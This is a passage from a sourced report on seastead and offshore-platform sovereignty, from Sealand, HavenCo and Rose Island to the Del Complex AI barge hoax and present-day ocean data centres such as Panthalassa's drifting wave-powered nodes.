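The founders also knew very little about ships. None of them had checked the vessel's safety certificates, which expired on the day they bought it, so it had to go into dry dock in Gibraltar before it could cross the Atlantic. Fuel cost about $12,000 a day. On 18 December, with the ship still at sea, they sold it to a scrapyard in India and promised to refund deposits.

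That sale then fell through because of the rules on exporting hazardous waste. Ambassador Cruise Line, a new British company, bought the ship, which nobody would insure as a floating town, and renamed it *Ambience*. Old Salt Blog's *MS Satoshi, Attempt to “Seastead” on a Bitcoin Cruise Ship Fails, Not Surprisingly* reported that it was due to start cruising in April 2022.

Quirk wrote that Ocean Builders was working on "blockchain insurance" to get around the problem. Seasteaders could agree to share one another's losses, but a flag state would have to accept their policy as proof of cover. The scheme would therefore need permission from the authorities it was meant to avoid.

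### Houses close to shore

After the *Satoshi*, Ocean Builders went back to its floating houses. A profile by the engineering company ABB, written some time after the pandemic began, describes a SeaPod with 73 square metres of living space, solar panels and a desalination system. The design should stay stable in waves of up to five metres, but Romundt said he would always recommend calm water. He claimed the factory could already make three pods a day, though it had not yet fully assembled one.

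The planned locations show how far the company's aims had changed. The first pod was to float a few metres from the shore, with a walkway to land, and the next few beside an island about a kilometre from the factory. A "mega-development" would follow about 5 km out, which is less than 3 nm and deep inside Panama's territorial sea. Romundt said some customers wanted to live 1,000 km from land, but this was not a near-term prospect. Others preferred to put their pods on land, so the company brought out a land version.

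Ocean Builders was still in Panama in January 2025, when Koch came up from a capsule under one of its floating homes after 120 days, a Guinness world record for living underwater. The stay was good publicity for the company's engineering, but after more than five years in Panama the company had not founded a self-governing community, and Panama could regulate its houses like any other waterfront property.

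### What a host can give and take back

Panama was easier to persuade than French Polynesia, mostly because Ocean Builders needed so little. A factory, a marina and a few houses near the shore did not require a new law, and an anchored cruise ship could bring tourists without taking anyone's fishing ground. When the company asked for an exemption from the rules for ships, Panama refused. Blue Frontiers' whole plan depended on a special zone, so French Polynesian politicians had to defend new privileges for foreigners to the people whose lagoon it was.

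French Polynesia never gave the seasteaders permission, though people often describe it as having withdrawn it. It agreed to study the idea, let the agreement lapse and declined to go further. A zone established by law would have been safer than a memorandum, because a government would have needed a vote in the assembly to abolish it. But the assembly could still have repealed the law, and Paris would have kept control over visas.

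Neither case shows what would happen to a finished seastead whose host changed its mind. Its owners would have far more to lose than the planners in Tahiti, who lost a year's work and some consultants' fees. To tow twelve concrete platforms out from behind a reef, they would need a deep enough passage, calm weather and another government willing to take them in. Moving would be much harder for them than it was for the Bajau Laut, who lived on their boats. Ocean Builders did find another host when it moved from Thailand to Panama, but it could take only its people and plans and had to leave the cabin behind.

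## Why were some platforms destroyed and Sealand left standing?

Roy Bates occupied Sealand, a wartime gun platform off Suffolk, without permission in 1967, and his family has held it ever since. In the 1960s the Netherlands also shut down a broadcasting platform off its coast, Italy demolished a self-declared republic in the Adriatic, and American courts stopped two groups from founding countries on reefs off Florida. All four sites lay outside the territorial sea as it then was, so distance from the coast does not explain why only Sealand survived. British officials several times considered removing Bates. In 1968 they decided that he was doing too little harm to justify using force or passing a special law.

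| Project | Dates | Distance from shore (territorial limit then) | Declared purpose | State's legal ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REM Island, Netherlands | 1964 | About 10 km (3 nm, or 5.6 km) | Commercial radio and television | A new act applying Dutch law to North Sea installations | Dutch forces boarded it and stopped the broadcasts |
| Rose Island, Italy | 1968–1969 | About 11 km (6 nm, or 11.1 km) | An independent republic | A demolition order from the local harbour office | Demolished |
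| Triumph and Long Reefs, Florida | 1960s, final ruling 1970 | About 7 km (3 nm) | Two rival new countries | Federal control of building on the continental shelf | Injunction stopped the work |
| Sealand, England | 1967 to the present | About 11 km (3 nm until 1987) | A radio base, then a principality | None that worked in 1968; the territorial sea since 1987 | Left in place |

All four coastal states have since extended their territorial seas to 12 nautical miles, so every one of these sites would now lie in sovereign waters.

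### A television station off the Dutch coast

An Irish shipyard built REM Island, a steel platform on legs, for the Dutch company Reclame Exploitatie Maatschappij. From the summer of 1964, the platform broadcast commercial radio and television to Dutch households, whose public broadcasters carried no advertisements. The owners relied on the platform's position outside the three-mile limit, where Dutch broadcasting law did not apply, and did not declare a country.

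On 3 December 1964, the Dutch parliament passed an act applying Dutch criminal law to installations on the bed of the North Sea off the Dutch coast. Two weeks later, Dutch forces boarded the REM Island platform and stopped its broadcasts.

The Dutch act went further than the treaties of the time clearly allowed. The 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf gave coastal states rights over the seabed beyond their territorial sea, but only for exploring it and exploiting its natural resources, which did not include broadcasting television. The argument for the act was that a fixed platform, unlike a ship, has no flag state, so the Netherlands was not taking jurisdiction away from another state. This is a fair answer to another government but a weaker one to the owners, who had chosen the site because no law forbade it.

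REM Island does not quite belong among the destroyed platforms, because the Dutch government kept it for decades as a measuring station, and it later became a restaurant in Amsterdam. The government had wanted to stop the transmissions and did not object to the platform itself. Some of REM's supporters founded TROS, a broadcaster that got airtime in the public broadcasting system.

### A republic off Rimini and two off Florida

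Rose Island was a platform in the Adriatic that two Italians built in 1968 and declared an independent country. Hobbs and Williams, in *Micronations*, put it 300 metres outside Italian territorial waters. Grimmelmann (2012), in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, gives its area as 400 square metres and its distance from the coast as seven miles. Italy claimed six nautical miles of territorial waters at the time, so the two distances agree.

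The harbour office at Rimini ordered the builders to demolish the platform. They appealed to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, arguing that the 1958 Convention on the High Seas gave individuals as well as states free use of the high seas. The court rejected this argument on 14 November 1969, holding that the convention created rights and duties only between Italy and other states, so private citizens could not use it against their own government. Seasteaders who rely on article 87 of UNCLOS face the same difficulty.

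Hobbs and Williams place the demolition after this ruling. Most popular accounts say navy divers blew up the platform in February 1969, nine months before the ruling. If those accounts are right, the ruling came too late to affect the platform.

The United States sued much earlier in construction, in the case over the Grand Capri Republic and Atlantis, Isle of Gold. Louis Ray, the contractor behind Grand Capri, had only begun to sink caissons (large chambers used as underwater foundations), according to Ruskell's *United States v. Ray*, a short summary for law students. The Atlantis Development Corporation joined the case to press its rival claim.

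In *United States v. Ray*, the trial judge ruled for the government (Fulton, 1969). On appeal, Judge Ainsworth recorded that the Atlantis company expected its reefs to be worth a billion dollars. Ray's group planned some sort of defence force but did not intend to attack the Coast Guard or the Navy.

The government relied on existing law. In *United States v. Ray* (1970), the appeal court cited the old federal ban on obstructing navigable waters and a provision of the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act that extended control of such obstructions to artificial islands on the shelf. Congress had passed that act in 1953 with oil in mind. The court also thought the United States had an important interest in preventing a new nation four and a half miles from Florida. It did not have to decide whether either republic could have become a state, since neither had the right to build.

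### Cutting off the pirates' advertisers

A radio ship, unlike a fixed platform, can sail away from a boarding party or change its flag. European governments therefore targeted the people on land who kept offshore stations in business. A Council of Europe agreement of 22 January 1965 committed each participating state to punish its own nationals, and anyone on its territory, for running an offshore station or helping one, including by supplying equipment, food, transport or advertisements. The agreement dealt mainly with ships and aircraft but let governments apply the same rules to structures on the seabed.

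Britain's version was the Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Act, which came into force on 14 August 1967. As Grimmelmann explains, it prohibited British subjects from taking part in broadcasts from the high seas and anyone in the United Kingdom from assisting, and it banned advertising on the stations. It could not stop a station that foreigners ran and supplied entirely from abroad, and Radio Caroline, the best-known pirate, kept broadcasting from ships for another two decades. But the act forced most of the others off the air because they depended on British advertising.

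UNCLOS later added powers of arrest at sea. Article 109 covers radio and television broadcasts to the general public from a ship or installation on the high seas, in breach of international regulations. The states that may prosecute the people responsible are the ship's flag state, the installation's state of registry, the accused's state of nationality, any state where people can receive the broadcast, and any state whose authorised radio suffers interference. Any of these states may also arrest the people on board and seize the equipment.

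Article 109 came too late to affect Sealand's founding, but the 1967 act outlawed the offshore radio business that Roy Bates had gone to sea to run.

### How Britain failed to evict Roy Bates

In 1965 Bates, a former army major, started a pirate station, Radio Essex, on Knock John, one of four forts that Britain had built in the Thames Estuary during the Second World War. Knock John turned out to be inside territorial waters, and in November 1966 magistrates fined him £100. On Christmas Day he shut the station down and moved to another of the forts, Roughs Tower, which was well outside the three-mile limit.

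Roughs Tower is a steel deck, 120 feet by 50, on two hollow concrete legs resting on the seabed. The government abandoned it in 1948. Radio Caroline wanted it too, and for much of 1967 Bates's men, including his 14-year-old son Michael, drove off boarding parties with an air rifle and petrol bombs.

Grimmelmann reconstructs the official response from government files. In April 1967 the Postmaster General, who was responsible for the airwaves, demanded the fort's immediate destruction. The prime minister agreed, provided that the other departments did. The Ministry of Defence was willing to make the fort uninhabitable, but only if the civil authorities first removed anyone living there, and nobody was sure they could. The government's law officers eventually advised that criminal law probably applied to British citizens on the fort, but that a civil action to recover possession would probably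 fail for lack of jurisdiction.

Officials then tried to pay Bates to leave. Under Operation Callow, they would tell him that the fort belonged to the ministry and offer him compensation, and marines would occupy it as soon as he left. They offered £5,000, but he asked for £90,000. The press found out that the marines were on standby and reported that the government meant to storm the fort.

That same August, army engineers blew up Sunk Head, an empty fort of the same design as Sealand that also stood beyond the three-mile limit. This is the best available evidence of what protected Sealand, because the obvious difference between the two forts was that Bates's people occupied Sealand.

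On 2 September 1967 Bates declared the Principality of Sealand. His wife Joan and some friends had come up with the idea over drinks in a pub.

Early the next year, customs officers refused to let Bates's boat leave harbour without a certificate of seaworthiness. Roy and Joan Bates told reporters that this had marooned their children on the fort. The officers pointed out that Bates could hire another boat, but the coverage continued, and they quietly gave way.

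### The ruling of 1968

In May 1968 Michael Bates fired a .22 pistol across the bow of a ship belonging to Trinity House, the English lighthouse authority, whose crew were working on a nearby buoy. Prosecutors charged Michael and his father with firearms offences when they came ashore. Officials considered occupying the fort while the two men were in court but decided that this "smacked of sharp practice".

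Mr Justice Chapman heard the case at Chelmsford that October. The prosecution had to show that an English court could try something that happened seven miles out to sea, and he considered two possible grounds. The first was the old jurisdiction of the Admiral, which had passed to the ordinary courts. It covered British ships, and foreign ships within three miles of the coast. The prosecution accepted that Roughs Tower was neither a ship nor within three miles of the coast.

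The second was Parliament's power over British subjects wherever they are. Chapman had no doubt that Parliament had this power, which it had used for murder, bigamy and treason, all crimes wherever a British subject committed them. But he read the Firearms Act as applying only within ordinary territorial limits, so he dismissed the case.

Chapman's ruling was much narrower than the finding of independence that Sealand's supporters often take it to be. Grimmelmann points out that Chapman said only that Parliament had not legislated for Sealand, not that it could not. By the same reasoning, an English court could have tried Bates for murder if he had killed someone on the fort.

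The Cabinet Office reviewed the matter on 5 November and, according to its minutes, considered the occupation undesirable because of the shooting and because someone might one day use the fort for something illegal. But Bates "was doing no actual harm, so far as was known", and the ministry did not need the fort. The Cabinet Office saw no pressing reason to evict him, and "certainly none that would justify the use of force" or a special act of Parliament. The government shelved a bill, drafted by the law officers, that would have let the Crown recover offshore structures it had built.

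Officials still considered Bates somewhat dangerous. For two years, Trinity House ships passing the fort carried armed guards, and the navy kept plans for retaking it with either a frigate or two helicopters.

### A prisoner on the platform

Sealand caused its most serious trouble in August 1978. Alexander Achenbach, a German businessman who had drafted its constitution, lured Roy and Joan Bates to Austria. His lawyer, Gernot Pütz, then landed on the fort by helicopter with several other men, locked up the Bateses' son Michael and put him on a boat to the Netherlands. A few days later the Bateses retook the fort at dawn, also by helicopter. Because Pütz held a Sealand passport, they tried him for treason, fined him 75,000 marks and kept him prisoner.

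West Germany protested at the detention of Pütz, one of its nationals. Britain replied that he was being held outside its jurisdiction. The Germans answered that his detention was "in a way an act of piracy", committed by British citizens just off the British coast. When a member of the House of Lords suggested towing the fort into territorial waters, the government dismissed the idea as impractical. Bates released Pütz at the end of September.

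Officials on both sides suspected a stunt. Pütz shook hands with his jailers when he left, and within months he was acting as the Bateses' lawyer in a complaint against one of his former companions. Even so, a friendly government had formally protested about a man in captivity and Britain still did nothing, so the "no actual harm" of 1968 seems to have meant no harm to Britain.

Sealanders like to say that Germany recognised them by sending a diplomat out to see Pütz. A German court had already ruled the other way. Before the coup, Achenbach had tried to give up his German citizenship on the ground that he was now a citizen of Sealand, and on 3 May 1978 the Administrative Court of Cologne held that Sealand was not a state. It reasoned that:

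- a man-made platform is not territory, because territory means part of the surface of the earth;
- Sealand's citizens were not a people, because they lived their lives elsewhere and shared no common life;
- its government provided none of what people need from birth to death, such as education or help in hardship.

Not all of the court's reasoning is convincing. Grimmelmann finds it odd that a place where people had lived for years should fail to be territory because it was concrete instead of soil. The court's definition of government would also exclude any state that chose to do very little for its citizens. Its finding on population is much harder to dispute. The court reached it even while accepting that 30 to 40 people lived on the fort permanently, when the usual number was four or fewer and sometimes one.

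### Inside British waters

Britain extended its territorial sea from three to twelve nautical miles on 1 October 1987. The change applied to the whole coast, but it put Sealand inside the limit and closed the gap in jurisdiction that had defeated the prosecution in 1968. Michael Bates and some partners had just bought equipment to relay radio stations from the fort, but they dropped the plan.

Sealand argues that it was already a sovereign state by 1987, so Britain could not absorb it. But no government had recognised it by then, and the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf did not allow anyone to claim the shelf without the coastal state's consent.

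The British government has said consistently since then that Sealand is under its jurisdiction, and the Inland Revenue confirmed in 2000 that this included tax. The government has been vaguer about who owns the fort. Grimmelmann cites research by the historian Grant Hibberd, who found departments trying to pass responsibility for it to one another. In 1997 the Treasury described Roughs Tower as "a portable chattel which happens to be resting on the seabed".

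In practice, little changed. In 1990 Sealanders fired rifle shots to warn off a naval support vessel, much as Michael had done in 1968, but this time in British waters. The police investigated, but there is no clear record of any result, and nobody evicted the family. When fire gutted much of the platform in 2006, a Royal Air Force helicopter flew the only man on board to hospital, a tug put out the flames, and the rescue services sent no bill.

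Roy Bates died in 2012, and Michael succeeded him as prince. Sealand is now a structure in the British territorial sea with a handful of caretakers, and no state recognises it. It sells titles of nobility online. When Hobbs and Williams checked, a lordship cost $44.99 and a dukedom $734.99.

### HavenCo

For a few years Sealand also had a data centre, HavenCo. Two American programmers, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, launched it in 2000 as a "data haven", where customers could store information beyond the reach of other countries' laws. They had met in Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean, but decided it was unsuitable because of its court orders and its laws on gambling and pornography. Sealand's government would allow almost anything except spam, hacking, child pornography and money laundering.

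In their business plan, HavenCo's founders predicted revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year. If Britain cut the network links, they planned to use satellites and connections to other countries. If Britain invaded, they expected legal action and diplomacy to follow, and in the worst case the company would accept British law and operate as an ordinary British hosting firm. They saw little danger in Sealand itself, reasoning that once their staff had occupied the platform, "we will control Sealand".

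In 2003 Lackey, who had by then left HavenCo, told a hackers' conference how it had really operated. There were hardly any servers and no nitrogen, although reporters had described a concrete leg full of servers in an atmosphere of pure nitrogen. The fibre-optic link to England arrived late, and its provider went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, which cut HavenCo off for two months. The replacement satellite link carried 128 kilobits a second, about as much as a good home connection at the time. Attackers who flooded the network with traffic could take it down for days.

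HavenCo had about ten customers, mostly gambling sites. Its cheapest plan cost $750 a month, and Lackey estimated that hosting there cost about ten times as much as on land. Grimmelmann explains that few people would pay the difference because keeping a company's records on Sealand does not protect the company. A court where it does business can order its managers to produce the records and jail them if they refuse. A gambling site that needed to take payments in a country usually had to set up a company there, and it was then easier to rent servers there too. Lackey concluded that "sovereignty alone has little value without commercial support from banks". Serious criminals did not need HavenCo either, because they could rent a server elsewhere with a stolen credit card.

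HavenCo's relations with Sealand also broke down. HavenCo had originally agreed to pay Sealand large amounts of cash from its profits, but it never made a profit. In May 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur, Alex Tan, offered to stream films from Sealand without the studios' permission, playing each legally bought disc to one customer at a time. The royal family refused because they feared that the United States would pressure Britain, which would then pressure Sealand. Lackey complained that HavenCo now faced more restrictions than an American internet provider.

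That November Lackey agreed to hand over control in return for a restructuring of HavenCo's debts. He says Sealand broke the agreement within days, shut him out, kept his computers and owed him $220,000. Michael Bates disputes this and says he also put a great deal of time and effort into the company for almost no return. HavenCo's new management banned copyright infringement and pornography that would be illegal in the European Union. The company's website went offline in 2008.

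The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu attribute this to state power, which governments exert over a data haven through the banks and other businesses it depends on. The case of Tan's films supports them, since the mere prospect of British pressure was enough. But no government ever cut HavenCo's cable or blocked its payments, and it was short of customers before the films came up. Grimmelmann thinks HavenCo suffered from having too little law. It had gone to a place where no outside court had authority, so it had no court to turn to when its host took over the business. This explains how Lackey lost the company, though by then it was worth little because it had too few customers.

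### Gap in the law, cost of removal, or lack of harm?

The gap in the law gave the Bateses time at the start, but not lasting protection. In 1967 the government could not identify a court that would order Bates off the fort, and by the time a judge confirmed the problem, the family had been there for more than a year. But Parliament could have closed the gap at any time. The Dutch closed a similar one within months of REM Island's first broadcasts, and the British bill was already in draft. The British gap has been closed since 1987, without any effect on the Bateses.

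The navy could easily have removed the family, but ministers had political reasons to avoid it. The occupants were a war veteran with a gift for publicity, his wife and their two children, and the family had a record of throwing petrol bombs at visitors. Someone could have died over a fort that nobody wanted. The fate of Sunk Head suggests how much this risk mattered. Yet the Dutch boarded REM Island even though it had staff aboard, so having people on a platform makes removal politically harder but does not rule it out.

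The Dutch had a strong reason to act against REM Island because it was broadcasting every day to a national audience. The British had no such reason to act against Sealand, which never became a regular radio station, partly because the 1967 act had cut off the advertising money and partly because the Bateses were careful. Roy Bates told an American interviewer in 2001 that he would do nothing "anti-British or unethical", and the family's refusal of Tan's films is consistent with that.

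Sealand's name gave no protection to activities that a government objected to. In 1988 the American broadcaster Allan Weiner anchored a radio ship off Long Island under the Sealand flag, and the US government had a restraining order served within three days of the first broadcast.

Lack of harm cannot fully explain why Sealand was left standing, because Italy demolished Rose Island even though it did little damage to the country. Rose Island was easy to remove because it was new, no armed family lived on it, and the courts were willing to uphold the harbour office's order. The best explanation for Sealand is therefore that removing it would have been too difficult relative to the harm it caused. Officials gave this reason directly in November 1968.

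Galea's thesis opens with a 1970 prediction by Elizabeth Young, a writer on the law of the sea. Young expected coastal states to react to artificial islands only if they thought a national interest was at stake, and to tolerate those that kept clear of shipping and other people's radio frequencies. Sealand mostly avoided interfering with radio but did not always keep out of the way of shipping.

### How states treat micronations in general

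Hobbs and Williams surveyed micronations on land and at sea and found that governments' responses range from indifference to force. All of the governments denied that the micronation had any standing in international law and dealt with its founders under domestic law.

Leonard Casley declared his Australian wheat farm the independent Principality of Hutt River in 1970, after a dispute over quotas. Australia ignored the secession, and did not reply when he declared war for two days in 1977. But it went on demanding income tax, and in 2017 a judge called the arguments against paying it "gobbledygook". Casley paid local rates for many years but called them a gift. Britain also left alone the Greenpeace activists who occupied Rockall, a British rock in the North Atlantic, in 1997 and proclaimed it the state of Waveland. They left after 42 days.

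Hobbs and Williams place the Tongan annexation of Minerva and the Thai operation off Phuket at the other, "violent" extreme. That is a strong word for either, since Tonga found nobody living on the reefs and the Thai navy found the cabin empty. Croatia's treatment of Liberland is a better example. Liberland's founder, Vít Jedlička, claimed a small uninhabited piece of land on the Danube that neither Croatia nor Serbia claims. Croatian police have detained and fined his supporters for crossing the border there, and Croatia has banned Jedlička from entering.

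Liberland had done no more damage than Sealand. Hobbs and Williams attribute Croatia's response to fear of setting a precedent. The prime minister of Fiji had expressed the same fear about Minerva, as had the Thai navy about the seastead cabin. Britain had less reason to worry, because Sealand's imitators would have needed a disused fort outside territorial waters, and the army had already blown up one such fort, Sunk Head. In March 1968, two of Bates's own men tried to found a state on Shivering Sands, another wartime fort, but they ran short of food and had to call for rescue.

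## Does any offshore data centre claim to be independent?

One proposal did, but it was an art project. In October 2023 Del Complex, which called itself an AI research company, announced a barge full of AI chips that would be a sovereign state, free of AI regulation. The barge did not exist. Companies in China, Japan and the United States are now putting computers in the sea for power, cooling and space, and none appears to claim independence. HavenCo, which relied on Sealand's claim to sovereignty, is the closest real precedent for Del Complex's idea.

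### A barge with its own army

Del Complex announced the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster on X on 30 October 2023, the day President Biden issued an executive order on AI. The order required companies to tell the government if they were training a very powerful model. Del Complex wrote that this order and the EU's AI Act aimed to "centralize control under guise of safety", and that "the solution is at sea", according to Vice's *Is a Rogue AI Company Training Powerful AI on a Barge*.

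The barge would run on solar power, have armed guards and carry more than 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which AI companies used to train their models. Techopedia's *An Independent AI Nation in the Sea to Bypass Regulations* found that the security contractor's website had the motto "Moonless sky. Swords in shadow" and little else.

Del Complex based its claim to statehood on the four Montevideo criteria, with the workers as the permanent population and the barge as the territory. Tom's Hardware's *Del Complex Proposes Floating AI Data Centers in the Ocean* answered that meeting the criteria "only gets you into the conversation", and asked which governments would want relations with such a country.

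The engineering did not work either. Data Center Dynamics' *Solar powered AI barges loaded with GPUs proposed to bypass AI regulations* put the hardware at about $300 million and its power demand at about 100 megawatts (MW), far more than solar panels on a barge could supply. Those two figures are inconsistent. At $30,000 each, $300 million buys 10,000 chips, which draw up to 700 watts apiece, or 7 MW in all. The 100 MW figure fits 10,000 servers with eight chips each. But even 7 MW around the clock would take well over ten hectares of panels, still too many for a barge. Del Complex later added gas turbines and a steam turbine to the design.

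The announcement got more than 2.2 million views within days, and many people who replied believed it. TechRadar's *The first AI nation* reported the barge as a real product. John Carmack, a well-known games programmer who now works on AI, asked when the battery storage would be used. Vice listed Tom's Hardware among the outlets that were fooled, although the Tom's Hardware article says that Del Complex does not seem to be a real company.

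### Artwork or company?

The barge was fiction, though Del Complex may well be a registered company. Vice noticed that Del Complex called itself an "alternate reality corporation", that some of the pictures on its website were AI-generated, and that it sold clothing and NFTs (digital collectibles). Vice traced the project to Sterling Crispin, who said he would answer its questions in character, as a Del Complex researcher. Art Blocks' *Sterling Crispin* describes him as a conceptual artist and software engineer who has exhibited at the Venice Biennale.

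After the article came out, Crispin objected that Del Complex was "a legally recognized corporation", that he worked there full-time and that he did not "deal in satire". All of this could be true even if there is no barge, since an artist can register a company and be serious about his art. He also said that Del Complex made "hyperstitional" products. Hyperstitions are fictions that become real because people believe in them and act on them.

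Techopedia found that the pictures of the barge were altered photographs of the *Estrella del Mar III*, a floating power station Siemens Energy built for Santo Domingo. Del Complex later specified a steam turbine, the SST-600, that is also a Siemens model, so the engineering may have come from the same source as the pictures.

The project's job advertisements drew real applicants. Crispin told Data Center Dynamics that Del Complex's report on its applicants used data from people who had answered a LinkedIn advertisement. He showed Vice evidence of 30 applications on LinkedIn, while Del Complex claimed 426 in total.

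The attention the barge received is poor evidence of demand. People can read a post without wanting to become customers, and HavenCo's press coverage brought it few. The barge would also have been a bad investment as a way around the executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Anyone who had spent $300 million to avoid the order would have lost the main reason for being at sea in under fifteen months.

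### On the seabed off Shanghai

The largest project now running is an underwater data centre off Shanghai's Lingang Special Area. Its developer is HiCloud, a Chinese company founded by a marine-electronics business in 2020. Data Center Frontier's *Innovations in Offshore Data Centers* gives its capacity as 24 MW, after a first phase of 2.3 MW. *AI's land problem is pushing data centers into the ocean* (Kshetri, 2026) puts the cost at $226 million. HiCloud launched the project in June 2025 and began full commercial operations in May 2026.

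The servers sit in sealed vessels about 35 metres down, where seawater cools them, and an offshore wind farm supplies power. HiCloud says the whole facility uses less than 1.15 watts for every watt its computers use. The developer estimates that it uses 22.8% less electricity than a data centre on land, and the highest estimate is over 30%.

The project depends heavily on China. Its reported users include the state-owned company China Telecom, and the government promotes underwater data centres as part of its plans for green computing and the marine economy. The vessels sit on the seabed near the coast, so China has jurisdiction over them, and officials on land could disconnect them without sending a ship.

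### At the pier in Yokohama

Japan's trial is much smaller. On 25 March 2026 the city of Yokohama and four companies, including the shipping line NYK and NTT Facilities, began running a data centre in a shipping container on a small floating platform at the city's Osanbashi Pier. Solar panels and batteries on the platform power it. The partners will test how the equipment copes with salt and vibration until March 2027. Kshetri dates the opening to 2025, but Data Center Frontier and the partners' announcement both date it to 2026. The platform is in a Japanese port and the city is a partner, so the data centre is firmly under Japanese law.

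Another Japanese group, made up of the shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines, Hitachi and Hitachi Systems, agreed in March 2026 to develop data centres in second-hand ships. The data centres could start operating in 2027 at the earliest. Each ship would be moored in port and take power from the shore or a second vessel, according to TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026). Mitsui O.S.K. already runs a fleet and plans to use a port, so it should find insurance and permits easier to get than the owners of the *Satoshi* did.

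Most of the other ventures also plan to stay near land. The details below come from Kshetri, Data Center Frontier, TechSpot and Atomarine's website, *Offshore Power & Compute Infrastructure*.

| Venture | Plan | Stage | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keppel | Four-storey floating data centre | Construction began in 2026; opening due in 2028 | Singapore |
| City of Ulsan | Underwater centre for more than 100,000 servers | Planning began in 2025 | South Korea |
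| Aikido Technologies | Floating wind turbine with 10–12 MW of computing | 100-kilowatt prototype due in Norway in 2026; commercial unit due in 2028 | Off the UK coast |
| DeepGreen | Tidal-powered centres on the seabed | Has applied for US federal permits to study sites | Maine and Alaska |
| Atomarine | Barges of 75–100 MW, with gas power first and nuclear later | Design | Coastal waters |
| Mocean Energy | Wave and solar floats of about 500 kilowatts each | Announced in July 2026, after a sea trial at about 10 kilowatts | Far offshore, in regions with strong waves |

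### Panthalassa's drifting computers

Panthalassa, a company in Portland, Oregon, plans to operate much further from shore. It makes steel vessels, which it calls nodes, that generate electricity from waves to run AI chips on board. They have no anchor and no cable to land.

Panthalassa shares a backer with the seasteading movement. Peter Thiel, the Seasteading Institute's early funder, has backed the company since 2018 through his firm Founders Fund, according to GeoGarage (2026). In May 2026 he led a $140 million funding round, when the company was reportedly worth $1 billion (Rogelberg, 2026, *Peter Thiel is leading investment in an ocean data center*). On 3 December it announced another $250 million, at a valuation of nearly $2 billion (Turoczy, 2026, *Portland’s Panthalassa raises $250M more for wave powered data centers*).

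In Latitude Media's *Building inference data centers on the high seas*, chief executive Garth Sheldon-Coulson explained how a node works. The node floats upright with most of its hull under water. As it bobs, the shape of the hull forces seawater up a tube into a pressurised reservoir, and the water flows back down through a turbine. Another part of the hull pushes water backwards with each movement, so the node always moves forward and only needs steering. Seawater cools the chips, and the node exchanges data with land through SpaceX's Starlink satellites.

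The nodes are still small. The newest, Ocean 3, is 170 feet (52 metres) long and generates about 30 kilowatts. By early December 2026 it had reached its last stop before going to sea off Washington state, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. Panthalassa plans to launch its first commercial model, the roughly 200-kilowatt Ocean 4, in 2027. Matching the Shanghai site would take 120 Ocean 4 nodes, and running the chips that Del Complex imagined on one barge would take at least 35.

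Panthalassa also plans to use its nodes mainly for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' questions, whereas the rule that Del Complex wanted to escape was about training. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, which satellite links between nodes would make very hard.

### Which state is in charge of a node?

The law that applies to Panthalassa's nodes is less clear than the law for Shanghai or Yokohama. Shayle Kann, who interviewed Sheldon-Coulson for Latitude Media, listed jurisdiction among the open questions about a computing facility hundreds of miles from any coast. The Jerusalem Post reports that a node needs no permits because it has no tether or anchor.

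A drifting data-centre node avoids the permits needed to occupy the seabed or lay a cable, but drifting alone probably does not free it from coastal-state control. Within 200 nautical miles of the coast, article 56 of UNCLOS gives the coastal state rights over the production of energy from the water, which is what a node does. The United States is not a party to the treaty but claims an exclusive economic zone of the same width. OPB's *Vancouver gets a factory for floating wave-energy data centers* (2026) describes the nodes as floating "hundreds of miles from shore". Since 200 nautical miles is about 230 ordinary miles, a node could be inside or outside the zone.

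Beyond the EEZ, a node that counts as a ship would need a flag. Panthalassa does not appear to have named a flag state. But according to Construction Digital's *US Start-up Raises US$140m for Wave-Powered Data Centres*, it is working with classification societies, including Lloyd's Register, on maritime safety standards, as a company would if it meant to register its vessels in the ordinary way. The US government can also regulate Panthalassa's operations on land, including its offices in Portland and the factory it opened in Vancouver, Washington, in November 2026.

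### Power, water and neighbours

Panthalassa says that data centres on land face limited grid capacity, scarce cooling water, slow permits and harm to local communities, according to ESG Today's *Peter Thiel Leads $140 Million Capital Raise for Panthalassa*. Most of its competitors give similar reasons. Atomarine says that a grid connection takes four to seven years, while new chips can be installed in months. Space matters most in Singapore, where Keppel's floating building will take up no land. Public opinion matters in the United States. Kshetri cites a March 2026 Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their communities.

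Cooling alone has not made offshore data centres a viable business. In 2018 Microsoft sank 864 servers off Orkney, Scotland, and found that they failed at one-eighth the rate of similar servers on land. It still ended the project in 2024. Sealed servers are hard to repair or upgrade, and AI companies replace their chips often.

These motives mostly keep projects close to shore, where the customers and cables are. Panthalassa plans to go further out because the waves there are stronger. Sheldon-Coulson says that waves lose much of their energy as they cross the continental shelf, and that they average 4 to 4.5 metres over the year in the areas he wants to use. Bryson Robertson, an engineer quoted by TechSpot, adds that a power cable to shore can use up a project's budget before the technology is proven. If the power is in mid-ocean and a cable costs too much, it makes sense to put the computers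 there too, whether or not that helps them escape a government.

### Faster permits or freedom from the law?

Some of these companies and their investors do present the sea as a way to avoid officials. Clay Dumas, a Panthalassa investor, told the Wall Street Journal that growth would depend only on building a bigger factory, not on "how quickly you can move through a permitting office". Space Capital, another investor, says on its page *Panthalassa* that the company is building "in international waters", and lists permitting among the limits on land. Atomarine says its systems can "deploy anywhere on Earth", though it describes them as platforms for coastal waters.

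This is still a much smaller aim than that of Del Complex, which wanted to escape rules about what its computers did. Planning permission and grid approvals exist because a data centre on land has neighbours and draws on a shared power supply. A node in mid-ocean has no neighbours and makes its own power, so its owner can skip those approvals without claiming to be above the law. The owner still has to pay tax and obey export and AI laws in its home country. If governments made land, power and permits easy to get, Panthalassa would lose much of its sales pitch, but Del Complex's would be unaffected.

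Panthalassa's conduct gives little reason to think it wants to escape AI law. The company has sought political support in Oregon and Washington, and Thiel's statement on the May investment was about the demand for computing. Some suspicion is still reasonable, because Thiel has backed seasteading and a company that did want to escape AI law might keep quiet about it, especially after what happened off Phuket.

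The technology could still be useful to someone with other aims. A fleet of nodes would generate its own power and have much better internet links than HavenCo had, although for now SpaceX, an American company, owns those links.

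## What could states do to a data centre at sea that declared independence?

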